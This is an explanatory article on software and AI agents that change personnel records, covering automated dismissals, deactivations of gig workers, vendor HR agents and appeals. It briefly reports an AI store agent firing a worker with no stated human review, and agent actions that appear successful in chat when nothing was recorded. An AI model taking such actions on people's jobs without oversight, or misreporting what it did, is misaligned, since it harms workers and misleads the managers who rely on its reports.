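# AI agents and decisions about people's jobs: dismissal, pay, schedules, leave and access

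## What happens when software can change a personnel record?

Most employers keep a personnel record for each worker, an official entry that holds the worker's status, job, manager, pay, hours and dates of employment. Payroll, building security, scheduling and other systems take their data from it. A personnel action is a change to a person's employment or standing: a dismissal, suspension or demotion, or a change of title, pay, hours, leave or access. In a large organisation, the action takes practical effect when a person or program changes the record, not when a manager tells the worker in person or by letter.

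Software has had a part in personnel actions for decades. Researchers call the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers "algorithmic management", and much of that software simply applies a rule, a threshold or a calendar date. AI agents are newer. They are language models that pursue a task over many steps and can act through other software. Vendors of HR systems now sell agents with write access, which is permission to change records, not just read them. But the effect of a wrong entry on a worker depends mostly on the systems around the record, and the best-known case of such an error predates these agents.

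### The contract that nobody renewed

In 2018 Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, published a blog post called *The Machine Fired Me*. The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) reports that he was eight months into a three-year contract when his access to the building and its computers began to fail. The events took place in March 2017, and iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* (2018) gives the fullest timeline.

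It began when the recruiter who had found him the job phoned at seven in the morning to ask whether he was all right, because she had received an email about him. His manager knew of no problem. The next day his card failed at the parking gate and at the office door. Jira, the program his team used to track tasks, logged him out, and a colleague saw the word "Inactive" on the screen. The recruiter phoned again to tell him she had received notice by email that his job was over. His manager could not reactivate the Jira account and asked the support team for help.

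On 10 March the guard could not print a temporary pass because Diallo's name came up in red. His director learned from support that the system listed him as terminated from 1 March. Diallo recalls in the NZ Herald that she laughed, ordered support to restore everything and told him to come in the next day. When he did, he could get into only his Linux machine. He had even lost access to the service for logging his paid hours, according to the excerpt of his post in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. After lunch two security guards, acting on an emailed order, walked him out of the building, and neither his manager nor his director could stop them.

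Ibrahim Diallo stayed away from work for three weeks without pay while his case went by email to more and more senior people. They eventually found that his previous manager, who was supposed to renew his contract in the new system, had never done so. A larger company had just bought Diallo's employer and laid off that manager, who was working out a transition period from home. In ABC's *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018), Diallo explains that when the contract's end date arrived, the software started the termination without requiring anyone to confirm it. It sent hundreds of emails, each with an instruction for someone to remove part of his access.

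Nobody at the company had decided to dismiss him. The trigger was a missing entry, and the software treated the gap as a decision. (Legally this may be no excuse. Darren Gardner, an employment lawyer in Sydney, told ABC that a company which relies on an automated process to fire someone is itself making the decision.)

All of this comes from Diallo's own account, and the BBC report includes no reply from the employer. The press reports agree on the order of events and on the three weeks, but they draw on the same blog post and on interviews with him. The date is also slightly uncertain, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 35* dates the incident to 2014, which doesn't match the other sources. It seems safe to rely on the case for the mechanism, which is ordinary, but less safe to rely on it for the details.

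### How one field reaches the other systems

A record change spreads because other software relies on the record to determine who works there. Many personnel systems hold an end date for contract workers, and when that date passes with no renewal, the software changes their status from active to terminated. Diallo's case began with such a date. Connected systems then pick up the new status, either from a message sent by the personnel system or from a file they read on a schedule, often at night. The delay varies by system, which is probably why Diallo lost his access over several days rather than all at once.

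Account provisioning software automatically creates, changes or removes a worker's accounts when the personnel record changes. After a termination, it finds the person's accounts and cards and issues an order to disable each one. As Diallo described it in the NZ Herald, completing one order at his company triggered another. Disabling his key card sent security an email about a recently dismissed employee, and from then on any scan of the card was a red flag. Other orders went out for his Windows account, his Jira account and so on.

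It makes sense to build it this way, because someone dismissed for theft should not keep a working login for a week while an administrator finds time to close it. But the same speed also locks out someone dismissed by mistake, and it leaves the manager little time to respond. The director's repair probably failed because she asked support to restore the accounts while the record that controlled them still listed Diallo as terminated.

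Payroll software typically reads a worker's status, its effective date, the rate of pay and the approved hours. A worker marked as terminated drops out of the next pay run. If the effective date is in the past, the software may also treat pay for days already worked as an overpayment. Diallo's record listed him as terminated from 1 March, but he was still at work on the 10th.

His account does not cover benefits or scheduling, but they work in much the same way. Benefits software checks a worker's status, job and hours against each plan's rules, so a termination ends their benefits and a cut in hours sometimes does too. Scheduling software fills shifts from a pool of active workers with the right location and skills, so anyone no longer in the pool gets no shifts.

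In software from Workday, one of the largest HR vendors, many functions depend on fields like these. Workday's *Self-Service Agent Tools* (2026) lists what the company's AI agent for employees and managers can do. Editing a bank account requires an active worker status, the feedback tool does not accept feedback for terminated workers, and a shift swap works only between coworkers who share a schedule tag and a scheduling organisation. According to Workday's *Self-Service Agent Skills* (2026), the function for requesting payroll changes blocks any worker who has no pay group. So a person with a wrong status tends to lose access to the screens where they would have noticed or reported the error.

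Reversing a termination takes longer than carrying one out. Diallo's company let the process finish and then rehired him as a new employee, with new paperwork, a new direct deposit and a key card sent by courier. By then his co-workers had grown distant, some suspecting he had done something wrong, and he soon left for another job. He later argued that automated systems need a stop button. A reader quoted in the NZ Herald said that stopping a sequence should also roll back the steps it has already completed.

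### Why a title is more than a label

Dismissal is the extreme case. A change of job title is sometimes harmless, since many systems have a business title that does little more than appear in the staff directory. Changing the job profile or position behind the title can have larger effects, because employers commonly tie it to a pay grade, system permissions and a place in the approval chain.

In *People Leaders*, a set of guides for managers at Algonquin College in Canada, "Manager" is a security role in Workday that carries the authority to approve financial and personnel transactions. It goes to administrative employees who are responsible for a group of staff and have titles such as Chair, Dean and Director. The role depends on that responsibility rather than on the title, but an edit that moves someone from one such post to another can also remove the role. Oracle's *Performing Guided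 Self-Service Transactions in Manager Self-Service* describes forms for promoting, demoting and transferring an employee, all of which let a manager change the employee's position.

A wrong entry in a personnel record can in effect demote someone without anyone calling it a demotion. Suppose the entry moves a dean into a teaching post. Her staff's leave requests may go to somebody else. She may lose access to her team's records and the authority to approve spending, and the new post's maximum salary may limit her next pay rise.

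A change to one person's record can also affect other people. According to SAP's *Using Self-Service*, training material from another large vendor, the system automatically determines who must approve a change after a manager submits it. If approvals depend on who manages whom, a wrong entry for one manager also alters who checks the next change for everyone below that manager.

### Four degrees of automation

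Software can take part in any of these actions to different degrees. If a warehouse worker clocks in late six times in a month, software that only informs shows the supervisor the late arrivals. Software that recommends proposes a written warning, which the supervisor has to decide on and enter. Software that acts after approval prepares the warning and enters it when the supervisor agrees. Software that acts alone enters the warning itself, and the supervisor finds out later, if at all. In Diallo's termination, the software acted alone, following a calendar rule.

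Here, an automated decision is one that takes effect without a person having weighed it. Legal definitions differ, some of them considerably. An action that waits for approval can still be an automated decision, because a person can approve it without examining it, as when a supervisor approves forty warnings in two minutes. This is commonly called rubber-stamping. Human review means that a person with the authority and information to change a decision, whether proposed or completed, examines it.

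Many employers also require separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes an action cannot also approve it. Agents make this rule harder to apply. If a manager types a request, an agent turns it into a job change, and the same manager confirms it, it is unclear whether two parties have reviewed the change.

Each action has its own degree, and one product often spans several degrees. Workday describes an agent for shift work that recommends schedule changes, handles time entries in bulk and brings in managers "as needed". On gig platforms, where many workers have no personnel record in the usual sense, the counterpart of dismissal is deactivation, in which the platform stops a worker from working by blocking their account. A platform can do this at any of the four degrees.

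News reports often omit how much a person was involved in a decision. The summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) reports that Luna, an AI agent in charge of a shop, fired a worker for repeated lateness, but it does not mention whether a person reviewed the decision.

### How common the software is

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also has the best figures on how widely this kind of software is used. Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

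In the United States, 90% of managers reported that their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The countries differed even more in how extensively firms used the tools. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while most Japanese firms that had adopted any used only one type.

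It is easy to read too much into these totals. The OECD attributes the high rates to the breadth of the definition, which covers software that fully or partly automates a managerial task, even if it only collects data about workers or contains no AI. A program that only records working time would seem to qualify.

Across the six countries, 23% of managers said their firms used software to reward good performance and 14% said they used it to sanction poor performance. Sanctioning was less common than rewarding in every country. The adoption rate for tools that evaluate workers was 90% in the United States, 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. The survey has no breakdown by degree of automation, so the 14% could include both programs that flag a slow worker for a supervisor and programs that cut a bonus on their own. That figure therefore does not show how many firms let software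 discipline workers. The survey also came out in February 2025, before some of the agents now on sale.

Six in ten managers thought the software improved the quality of their decisions, yet nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern about it. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong. The inability to follow the software's logic was almost as common. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, but the OECD adds that measuring how well these work will take more research.

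Workers report less automated management than managers do. In a survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), around a third of working adults in the United States reported automated management of their tasks and schedules. Part of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked, since a manager could answer for the whole firm and reporting any one of 15 tools was enough to count. Another part may exist because workers cannot always tell when software has set their schedule.

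### What an agent adds to a workflow

The older way to change a personnel record is a workflow, in which a fixed form follows a route that the designers set in advance, so the same entries always take the same route. Norfolk State University's *Change Job*, a guide to Workday's ordinary screens, describes how a manager starts a job change, edits and submits it, and can then look up the remaining steps and their status. Fixed rules determine the approvers. After the last approval, the software updates the record, although in some cases with Oracle's software an administrator has to make the change by hand.

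An agent works from an instruction in ordinary language. A manager might type, "Move Dana to the Leeds office from Monday and make her team lead." The agent has to work out which Dana, which Monday, and whether "team lead" means a new line in the directory or a new job profile with a different grade. Then it has to pick the right form. Workday's tool for job changes chooses a template based on what the user typed, collects the data and submits it.

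This saves the manager a good deal of clicking, but it also moves some judgement into a component whose behaviour varies. Workday's *About Self-Service Agent* (2026) describes the agent's reasoning as "non-deterministic" and notes that it changes with continuous updates. Elsewhere in its documentation, Workday gives an example of an error that a user might have to correct, in which the agent mistakes Tuesday for Monday. An error of one day can matter quite a lot on a record where pay, cover and access all run from an effective date.

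Agents also choose their own steps and can work across several systems. ADP (2026), a large payroll company, distinguishes agents from earlier AI tools by their ability to plan, act and complete tasks with many steps. ServiceNow's *Use HCM AI agents for HR Service Delivery Advanced Integration with Workday* (2026) describes an agent that takes an employee's request for time off in one company's software and submits it in another's. Workday has announced an IT agent that would connect the two halves of the Diallo story. According to Rallies' *Workday Debuts AI-Powered Sana ITSM and Travel Agent with Automated Expense Coding*, the agent uses Workday's organisational data and approval chains to handle access changes and offboarding in real time, and early access is planned for the second half of 2026.

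The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* blames Diallo's dismissal on the absence of AI, arguing that the rule-based systems involved had no knowledge of what they were doing. A capable agent with access to his contract, the director's email and the badge logs could well have noticed that he was unlikely to have left, since he was eight months into a three-year term and his bosses wanted him there. But it would have needed both an instruction to check and the power to stop the orders going out. An agent could also set off the same chain of orders by misreading a request and making a well-formed but mistaken entry, which downstream systems would accept as valid.

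### What HR agents could do by the end of 2026

Workday's documentation is the most specific. Its Self-Service Agent has one set of functions for employees and another for managers. The manager functions in the table, all from the December 2026 list, involve other people's records.

| Personnel action | What a manager can do through the agent | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Title, job profile, location, cost centre | Start a job change and submit the data | For more complex changes the agent only supplies a link to the form |
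| Pay | Request a payroll input, such as an extra payment | Eligible workers on Workday Payroll only |
| Recorded hours | Create, edit, delete, approve or deny time entries for several workers | Edits cover at most 10 workers and 50 entries at a time |
| Time off | Approve or deny a pending request | One request at a time; a denial needs a comment |
| Leave of absence | Return a worker from leave | No bulk returns |
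| Availability | Change the days and times when a worker can work | Shifts already published stay as they are |

The table doesn't include dismissal. Workday's manager skill for core personnel changes has one action tool, which handles job changes. Workday has left out terminations, although vendors' ordinary screens have long offered them. Norfolk State's guide has a section on terminating an employee, and SAP's self-service menu for managers includes "Terminate/Retire".

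The less dramatic entries deserve as much attention. Workday's example of a time edit shortens a block from eight hours to six, which would lose an hourly worker two hours' pay. A manager can make edits like that for ten people in one request.

In nearly all of these cases, the agent acts at a manager's request and within that manager's own permissions. An employer can offer a skill to any group of staff, but the tools work only for people who have access to the underlying data. Whether a second person must approve a change depends on how the employer has set up each business process. Employees can also use the agent to edit their list of past jobs, and Workday documents that under one combination of settings these edits enter the record without approval. It recommends that employers with those settings disable the tool. An entry about a past job is a minor matter, but the example shows that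 changing a setting for another reason can remove an approval step.

Conversely, when someone acts as a delegate for a colleague, an action may at first appear successful in the chat window even though the system creates no event. A manager could wrongly believe that a leave approval went through.

Workday's Payroll Agent makes fewer changes to individual records. According to Workday's *Payroll Agent Skills* (2026), it finds workers who have not chosen how to receive their pay and notifies them. It also updates the calendars that American employers use for overtime rules when the calendars are about to expire. Another Workday product, for analysts, submits personnel changes through existing approval chains.

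ADP describes its agents more generally, by function. In January 2026 it launched agents that "think, plan and take action with human oversight" (ADP, 2026), on a platform with data on 42 million wage earners. CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Launches AI Agents to Solve Workforce Challenges* reports that the payroll agents check each run for unusual variances, suggest corrections and help carry them out under human oversight. On the four degrees, this falls somewhere between recommending and acting after approval, and the phrase "human oversight" is too vague to place it more exactly. SAP's training material describes a rule-based workflow, in which a manager starts a change to job, pay or employment status and the people the system has selected approve it.

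Vendors describe their goals for agents somewhat differently from how they document current products. In UC Today's *Workday Launches Sana AI Agent Platform to Automate HR and Finance Workflows*, Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, speaks of "autonomous HR driven by agents". In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the assurance that HR stays in the "driver's seat" and governs what Workday's agents create and complete. Agents can act autonomously in some actions while HR governs others, and the list of actions is growing. Workday's release notes (2026) list new or revised tools for the Self-Service Agent in most weeks of that autumn.

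Outside agents can also connect to Workday. In October 2026 the company published instructions for connecting them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that links language models to other software. Third parties sell connections as well. Composio's *Workday*, a kit of 85 tools for agents, includes one that starts a change to a worker's business title, given the worker's ID. Whether the request then waits for a person depends on how the employer has configured the process in Workday.

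## How have algorithms suspended and dismissed workers?

Ibrahim Diallo lost his job because of a contract date, but in most other documented cases the software had measured something about the person's work. Amazon's systems timed warehouse workers and delivery drivers, Uber Eats checked couriers' faces, and the Houston school district scored teachers on their pupils' test results. None of these systems was an AI agent, but an agent with write access could act on the same measurements.

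Five cases offer enough detail to compare what the software measured, what triggered the suspension or dismissal, what a person did and what recourse the worker had. Employers and workers disagree mostly about what a person did. No court or regulator has resolved this disagreement in either Amazon case or the Uber Eats case.

| Case | What the software measured | Trigger | What a person did | Recourse |
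|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouse, Baltimore, 2017–18 | Work rate and unexplained time away from the task | Several warnings | Managers could stop a warning; Amazon and its own lawyer disagree about the dismissal | Explaining an absence to a manager |
| Amazon Flex drivers, 2020 | Punctuality and delivery quality | A low rating, or an unspecified breach of terms | Disputed | Ten days to appeal by email, then arbitration for $200 |
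| Pa Edrissa Manjang, Uber Eats, 2021 | Whether his selfies matched his account | "Continued mismatches" | Disputed | No clear route, so he went to a tribunal |
| Sebastian Galassi, Glovo, 2022 | Nothing relevant to the action | A change of account status after his death | An employee disabled the account; software sent the explanation | A general contact form |
| Houston teachers, to 2017 | Pupils' progress in tests | A low score | Administrators acted on scores they could not check | Formal procedures, without the equations |

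### Slow work and late parcels

Amazon dismissed "hundreds" of people at one facility between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity quotas, according to a letter from its lawyer quoted in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019). Business Insider reports that the facility was in Baltimore and that the number was more than 300. The lawyer sent the letter in 2018 to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices, about a worker who had contested his dismissal.

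KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* gives the lawyer's account of the process. Software tracked each worker's output and "time off task" and generated a warning for a missed target or an unexplained absence from the work station. Managers asked workers every day about absences, such as bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, the system automatically fired the worker.

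Amazon categorically denied the last step, telling KUOW that its outside lawyer had made a mistake and that it was correcting the record with the board. According to Business Insider, Amazon confirmed the dismissals over productivity but said the rate had since fallen.

A signed letter to a federal agency is fairly strong evidence, but a lawyer writing one has a reason to stress automation, because a rule that applies to everyone is a good answer to a worker who feels singled out. Once the letter became public, Amazon had a reason to play automation down. Even if a manager approved every dismissal, the warnings behind it came from tracking data that can be wrong. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon warehouse workers for two years and interviewed 16 of them. They found discrepancies between the labour the system tracked and the labour people had put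 in, which someone then had to sort out by hand.

Amazon Flex is a delivery service whose contract drivers use their own cars. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) drew on interviews with former managers and 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly terminated them. The company's software checked whether drivers reached the delivery station on time, delivered within the expected window and followed customers' requests. It rated them Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk.

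Stephen Normandin had driven for Amazon Flex in Phoenix for almost four years when, in August 2020, Amazon sent him to apartment complexes before dawn, while their gates were still locked. The app's instructions were to leave the parcels at the main office, which was also closed. He called the customer and then driver support, without success. Around the same time, a parcel locker would not open, and after 30 minutes on the phone, support told him to return the parcels. His rating fell sharply and took six weeks to recover. On 2 October he could not log in, and an email told him that his standing had fallen below an acceptable level.

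Neddra Lira had delivered about 8,000 parcels for Amazon in Texas. When she found a nail in her tyre, she returned her load to the station at Amazon's request, and her rating dropped from Great to At Risk for abandoning the route. It recovered after several weeks. On 1 October 2020 Amazon emailed her that her standing was great. The next day it emailed her that she had violated the terms of service and could no longer work, but she never found out which term she was supposed to have violated.

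Both appealed. They received a series of replies under different first names, some apparently automated, and then, on 28 October, refusals that both carried the same name. Neither was paid in the meantime. Lira stopped paying her mortgage, and her car was repossessed two days after Christmas.

Amazon told Bloomberg that such complaints were anecdotal and that it investigates every appeal. It also told The Batch, an AI newsletter, that human managers review drivers flagged for poor performance and that an algorithm does not make the final decision. But former managers told Bloomberg that the company expected mistakes and decided that trusting the algorithms was cheaper than paying people to investigate them. A former support worker said that dozens of part-time seasonal staff handled problems for millions of drivers.

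These accounts may well be compatible, since a manager can look at every flagged driver and still not have time to find out about a locked gate. But much of the evidence about Amazon's intentions comes from unnamed former staff, and Amazon has not published figures that could be used to check it.

According to a person familiar with Amazon's system, its designers at first gave drivers too little time to reach the delivery station, and Amazon corrected this only after ratings fell widely. A fault that lowers many drivers' ratings at once is easier to notice than one that affects a single driver, because many drivers are unlikely to become unreliable at the same time.

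### A face that did not match

Pa Edrissa Manjang had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app, which used Microsoft's technology, began asking him for selfies more often. In 2021 Uber told him it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches". The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, helped fund his legal claim. Its press release, *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, attributes the removal to a failed check followed by an automated process, and adds that Uber gave him no effective way to challenge it. Uber later restored his access without fully explaining why.

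Manjang filed his claim in October 2021. Uber asked the employment tribunal to strike it out, and the tribunal refused after a hearing in May 2022. The parties settled before the final hearing, scheduled for 17 days in November 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the check had failed to recognise him or whether it discriminated by race. According to slides from a Discrimination Law Association event, Uber did not admit liability.

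Uber's own statements are hard to fit together. The company told BBC News that its checks include "robust human review". In a statement carried by theHRDIRECTOR, it also denied that automated face verification was the reason for his temporary loss of access. Yet mismatched photographs were the reason it had given Manjang. Perhaps a reviewer looked at the photographs and agreed with the software, which would make both statements true in a narrow sense. (The Amsterdam judgments on Uber and Ola turned on a similar question about what reviewers really did.)

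There is some reason to doubt the check, because Microsoft has admitted, according to BBC News, that its face recognition works less well for people from ethnic minorities. More frequent checks also produce more false rejections. For illustration, a courier wrongly rejected 1% of the time would have about two false rejections in 200 checks, and one wrongly rejected 3% of the time would have about six. A rule that counts repeated mismatches could then treat the software's errors as a pattern in the courier's behaviour.

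### The message after Sebastian Galassi's death

Sebastian Galassi was making a delivery in Florence for Foodinho, which runs Glovo's service in Italy, when he had a fatal road accident on 1 October 2022. On 3 October his account received a message that Glovo had deactivated it for failing to comply with the terms and conditions. Press coverage led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, to investigate, and its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reconstructs the events in detail.

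An operations manager, not an algorithm, decided to deactivate the account. Foodinho learned of the accident from a news agency on the evening of 2 October. The next morning the manager told an employee to do "as for the others" and disable the account. The company says this was to stop anyone else from using it. The system's list of reasons did not include death, so the record shows "other". The system then sent the standard message that followed every change of status, whatever the reason.

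Foodinho blamed human error. Garante Privacy rejected this explanation because the message resulted from how the company had configured the system and would have gone to any rider whose status changed. The manager's words also suggested that Foodinho had handled similar cases the same way before. The software gave a false reason for a decision that a person had made.

The same message misled living riders, because it presented deactivation as final and did not mention that they could contest it. When Foodinho suspected fraud, for example, it suspended the account and gave the rider six days to reply. If the rider did not reply, the company sent a termination letter. If the rider did, the operations team considered the explanation and either restored or closed the account. Foodinho used a separate process, known as a block, for problems that a rider could fix, such as an expired document or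 undeposited cash. The system sent the block notice automatically, and staff checked the rider's documents before lifting the block.

The inspectors also obtained totals, which platforms rarely publish. Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022 and blocked 53,861. It had 36,545 active couriers that year, counting anyone who had completed at least one order by late December. That is roughly one deactivation for every six active couriers, although some deactivated accounts may have belonged to people who had stopped delivering. Blocks outnumbered active couriers, so the count must include repeated blocks, inactive accounts or both.

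Staff at outside call centres carried out many of the deactivations. Garante Privacy found no evidence that, before February 2024, Foodinho had given them the necessary instructions. A record that a person closed an account is therefore weak evidence that they knew what to look for.

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million. Eurofound (2024), the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports that the decision concerned the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The decision covered much more than the message to Galassi, including location tracking and face recognition, so the fine doesn't show how seriously the authority took his case. The provisions listed in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* include the duty to protect people subject to automated decisions. Foodinho later said it would not contest the measures and would pay the fine at a reduced rate, according to the University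 of Padova Human Rights Centre. The authority gave it 150 days instead of 60 to comply with the requirements.

### A score that teachers could not check

In the US federal court case *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers and their union challenged the district's use of automated value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' progress. The district bought the scores from the software company SAS, whose system is called EVAAS.

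The software starts with the pupils' earlier test results and estimates how they would score after a year of average progress. It compares this estimate with their actual results and combines the differences into a figure for the teacher. EVAAS then divides that figure by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. In simplified form:

index = (actual average − expected average) ÷ standard error

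If a class is expected to average 60 but averages 56.4, the difference is −3.6. Dividing that by a standard error of 1.5 gives an index of −2.4, and anything below −2 falls in the lowest of five bands. If the teacher had fewer pupils, the standard error might be 3, and the same difference would give an index of −1.2, which is one band higher. The real calculation is far more complicated, partly because it draws on several tests and divides credit between teachers who share pupils.

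Teachers could not check their scores because SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that a teacher could not reproduce one from the available information. The teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either.

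Even a known mistake was hard to correct. Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' pupils, so correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have had to pay for this, and the rerun could have changed other teachers' scores.

In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the district's request to end the case without a trial. The US Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job in which the employee has a protected interest. That procedure must give the employee enough information to show that the employer's reasons are mistaken. Smith held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and he allowed this claim to go to trial. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for such decisions.

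Smith rejected the teachers' other main arguments, including their equal protection claim. They had also argued that value-added scores were too poor a measure to be a rational basis for dismissal, and he answered that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The surviving claim concerned whether teachers could verify their scores, and it would have applied equally to a very good measure.

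The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test the scores, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The ruling rests on the rights of public employees, so a courier or warehouse worker could not rely on it against a private company.

### What happens when drivers appeal

Rideshare drivers in Washington State have a better chance of a hearing than Normandin or Lira did. State law entitles them to notice of a deactivation and to an appeal, with help from a drivers' union. If negotiation fails, a panel that includes a neutral member can make a binding decision. In *FARESHARE*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) studied how the union handles these cases and built a tool for part of the work.

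Between July 2021 and December 2023, 80% of drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned. The union told the researchers that it had returned more than 1,400 drivers to work and recovered more than $3.5 million for them. The 80% figure does not measure the share of all deactivations that were wrong, because it leaves out drivers who never sought help or did not qualify for it. Most cases also end in a negotiated settlement, and a company may take a driver back because fighting the case would cost more. The union counts a case as a success if a driver whose deactivation was justified comes to understand the reason, which many drivers elsewhere never do.

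A driver who wins can claim lost wages under a formula:

lost wages = (earnings in the 84 days before deactivation ÷ 84) × days deactivated, plus 12% interest

A driver who earned $12,600 over those 12 weeks averaged $150 a day, so compensation for a 40-day deactivation would be $6,000 before interest. If the platform neither provides the earnings data nor accepts the union's evidence, a fixed rate of $200 a day applies instead.

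The arithmetic is easy, but the data can be hard to get. Union staff used to photograph or screenshot 12 weeks of earnings on a driver's phone, and the legal team then typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Deactivation locked some drivers out of the app, so they could not see the earnings history they needed for their claim.

Rao and colleagues spent six months working out with the union what FareShare should do. They built it on FairFare, an open-source program that collects drivers' trip data. A driver links an Uber or Lyft account, and an outside data service copies the trip history, which takes between two hours and a day. A lawyer then enters the deactivation date, and FareShare calculates the claim and produces a report for arbitration.

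The researchers tested the tool at the union from the end of December 2024 to the end of March 2025, and 122 users connected 178 accounts. When the tool worked, collecting a driver's earnings took two to three minutes, compared with 20 to 25 before, and producing a report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours. But data failed to transfer from 35 of the accounts (20%). Some drivers in Seattle were alarmed when Uber warned them of a login from Chicago. Staff kept collecting screenshots as further evidence.

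FareShare also let the lawyers check the companies' records. In one case, they used location data to confirm a trip the company had left out. The study measured time, errors and ease of use, so it does not show whether drivers won more cases or received more money. The tool calculates what a wrongful deactivation cost the driver, but it cannot show that the deactivation was wrongful.

Workers without a union or panel to support them often can't take an appeal further than a support chat. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people with knowledge of the sector in India. Workers used chat support more than any other feature, but it handled deactivations and penalties poorly, and they wanted a person to take over within a fixed time. Many also believed that human teams were making decisions that were in fact automated, which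 could lead a worker to spend an appeal trying to persuade someone who was never involved.

### Three causes of wrongful dismissal

Some workers lose their jobs because the data are wrong. At Foodinho, a bug closed the app during face checks and the system recorded a failed attempt, which the company acknowledged could block riders without justification. It suspended the checks in July 2022 and began to bring them back in February 2023. Diallo's missing renewal was a similar error, and Manjang's mismatches may have been too. Such errors can usually be fixed if the worker can find out what the record contains and someone has the authority to change it.

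Normandin's parcels did go undelivered, and every entry about them may have been accurate, but the rating did not account for the locked gates and the broken locker. Former employees told Bloomberg that the engineers had tried to allow for traffic jams and access problems that the system could not detect. They evidently did not always succeed. An appeal that only compares the rating with the delivery records will confirm the rating. The reviewer also has to give some weight to evidence from outside the system, such as Normandin's calls to support.

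A penalty can also be too heavy when the finding is correct and complete. Under Foodinho's procedure, a rider who did not answer an accusation within six days lost the account, usually for good, even if the system was right that no answer had arrived. Lira's puncture is a mixed case because she did abandon the route, but she had a good reason, and her rating fell straight past Fair to At Risk. Rechecking the facts does not change a penalty that the company fixed in advance for everyone, so somebody has to be able to choose a lighter one.

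Workers often cannot tell which of these problems affected them. A Houston teacher with a low score could not know whether a pupil's result was missing, whether the model had ignored something important about the class, or whether the score was fair but dismissal was too harsh. Lira did not know which rule she had broken, so she had nothing specific to contest.

### How far publicised cases show frequency

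Publicised cases cannot show how often algorithms wrongly dismiss people. Reporters look for workers who seem blameless, and regulators tend to act on cases that have already caused a scandal. Penalties that are too harsh for a real fault probably look rarer than they are, because a worker who was late without an excuse makes a less appealing story. Settlements remove other cases from view before anyone has established the facts. Four of the 15 Flex drivers who spoke to Bloomberg said Amazon had wrongly terminated them, but the 15 were not a representative sample, so 27% is not a reliable estimate of the rate among all Flex drivers.

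Administrative figures are better, but they measure different things. Amazon's dismissal of about 300 workers in Baltimore shows that productivity dismissals were common at one site, and Foodinho's totals give the number of deactivations in a year, but neither shows how many were mistaken. The figures from Washington include reversals, but only for drivers who reached the union and qualified for its help.

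It is hard to estimate how often a platform wrongly deactivates drivers from the reversal rate alone. Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 100 of them appeal with a union's help, and 80 win, with every appeal decided correctly. The error rate would be 8% if all the drivers who did not appeal deserved deactivation, and 98% if none of them did. Drivers with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which suggests a rate towards the lower end, but those who speak little English or need other work immediately may not appeal even if their cases are strong.

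Narrowing that range would require randomly sampling all deactivations, including uncontested ones, and examining each using both the platform's data and the worker's account of events. The regular reporting required by Colorado's deactivation law should at least supply the totals. For now, the more than 1,400 reinstatements in Washington show that reversals are not isolated events, and the individual cases are most useful as evidence of how the mistakes happen.

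## What have automated systems done to schedules, leave and pay?

Workers can lose a lot of income without losing their jobs. A shop can send someone home early, a delivery platform can make a courier wait to book shifts until most others have chosen, and a payroll program can underpay a new parent on approved leave. None of these workers gets a dismissal letter, and few have an appeal panel like the one open to Washington's drivers.

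### From a sales forecast to a shift

Scheduling software for shops usually starts with last year's sales, according to *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018). To plan week 20, a company takes the store's sales or customer numbers from week 20 of the previous year, and an algorithm adjusts them for factors such as the weather and business trends. Another algorithm turns the expected sales into hours of labour. The software assigns the full-time workers' hours first, then divides the rest among the part-time staff according to when they have said they can work.

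Suppose a shop expects to sell $40,000 of goods in a week and plans one hour of labour for every $125 of sales, or 320 hours. Five full-time workers take 200 of those hours, and 12 part-timers share the other 120, or ten hours each. If the forecast drops by 10%, the shop needs 288 hours. The full-timers still get their 200, so the part-timers share 88 and lose 27% of their hours.

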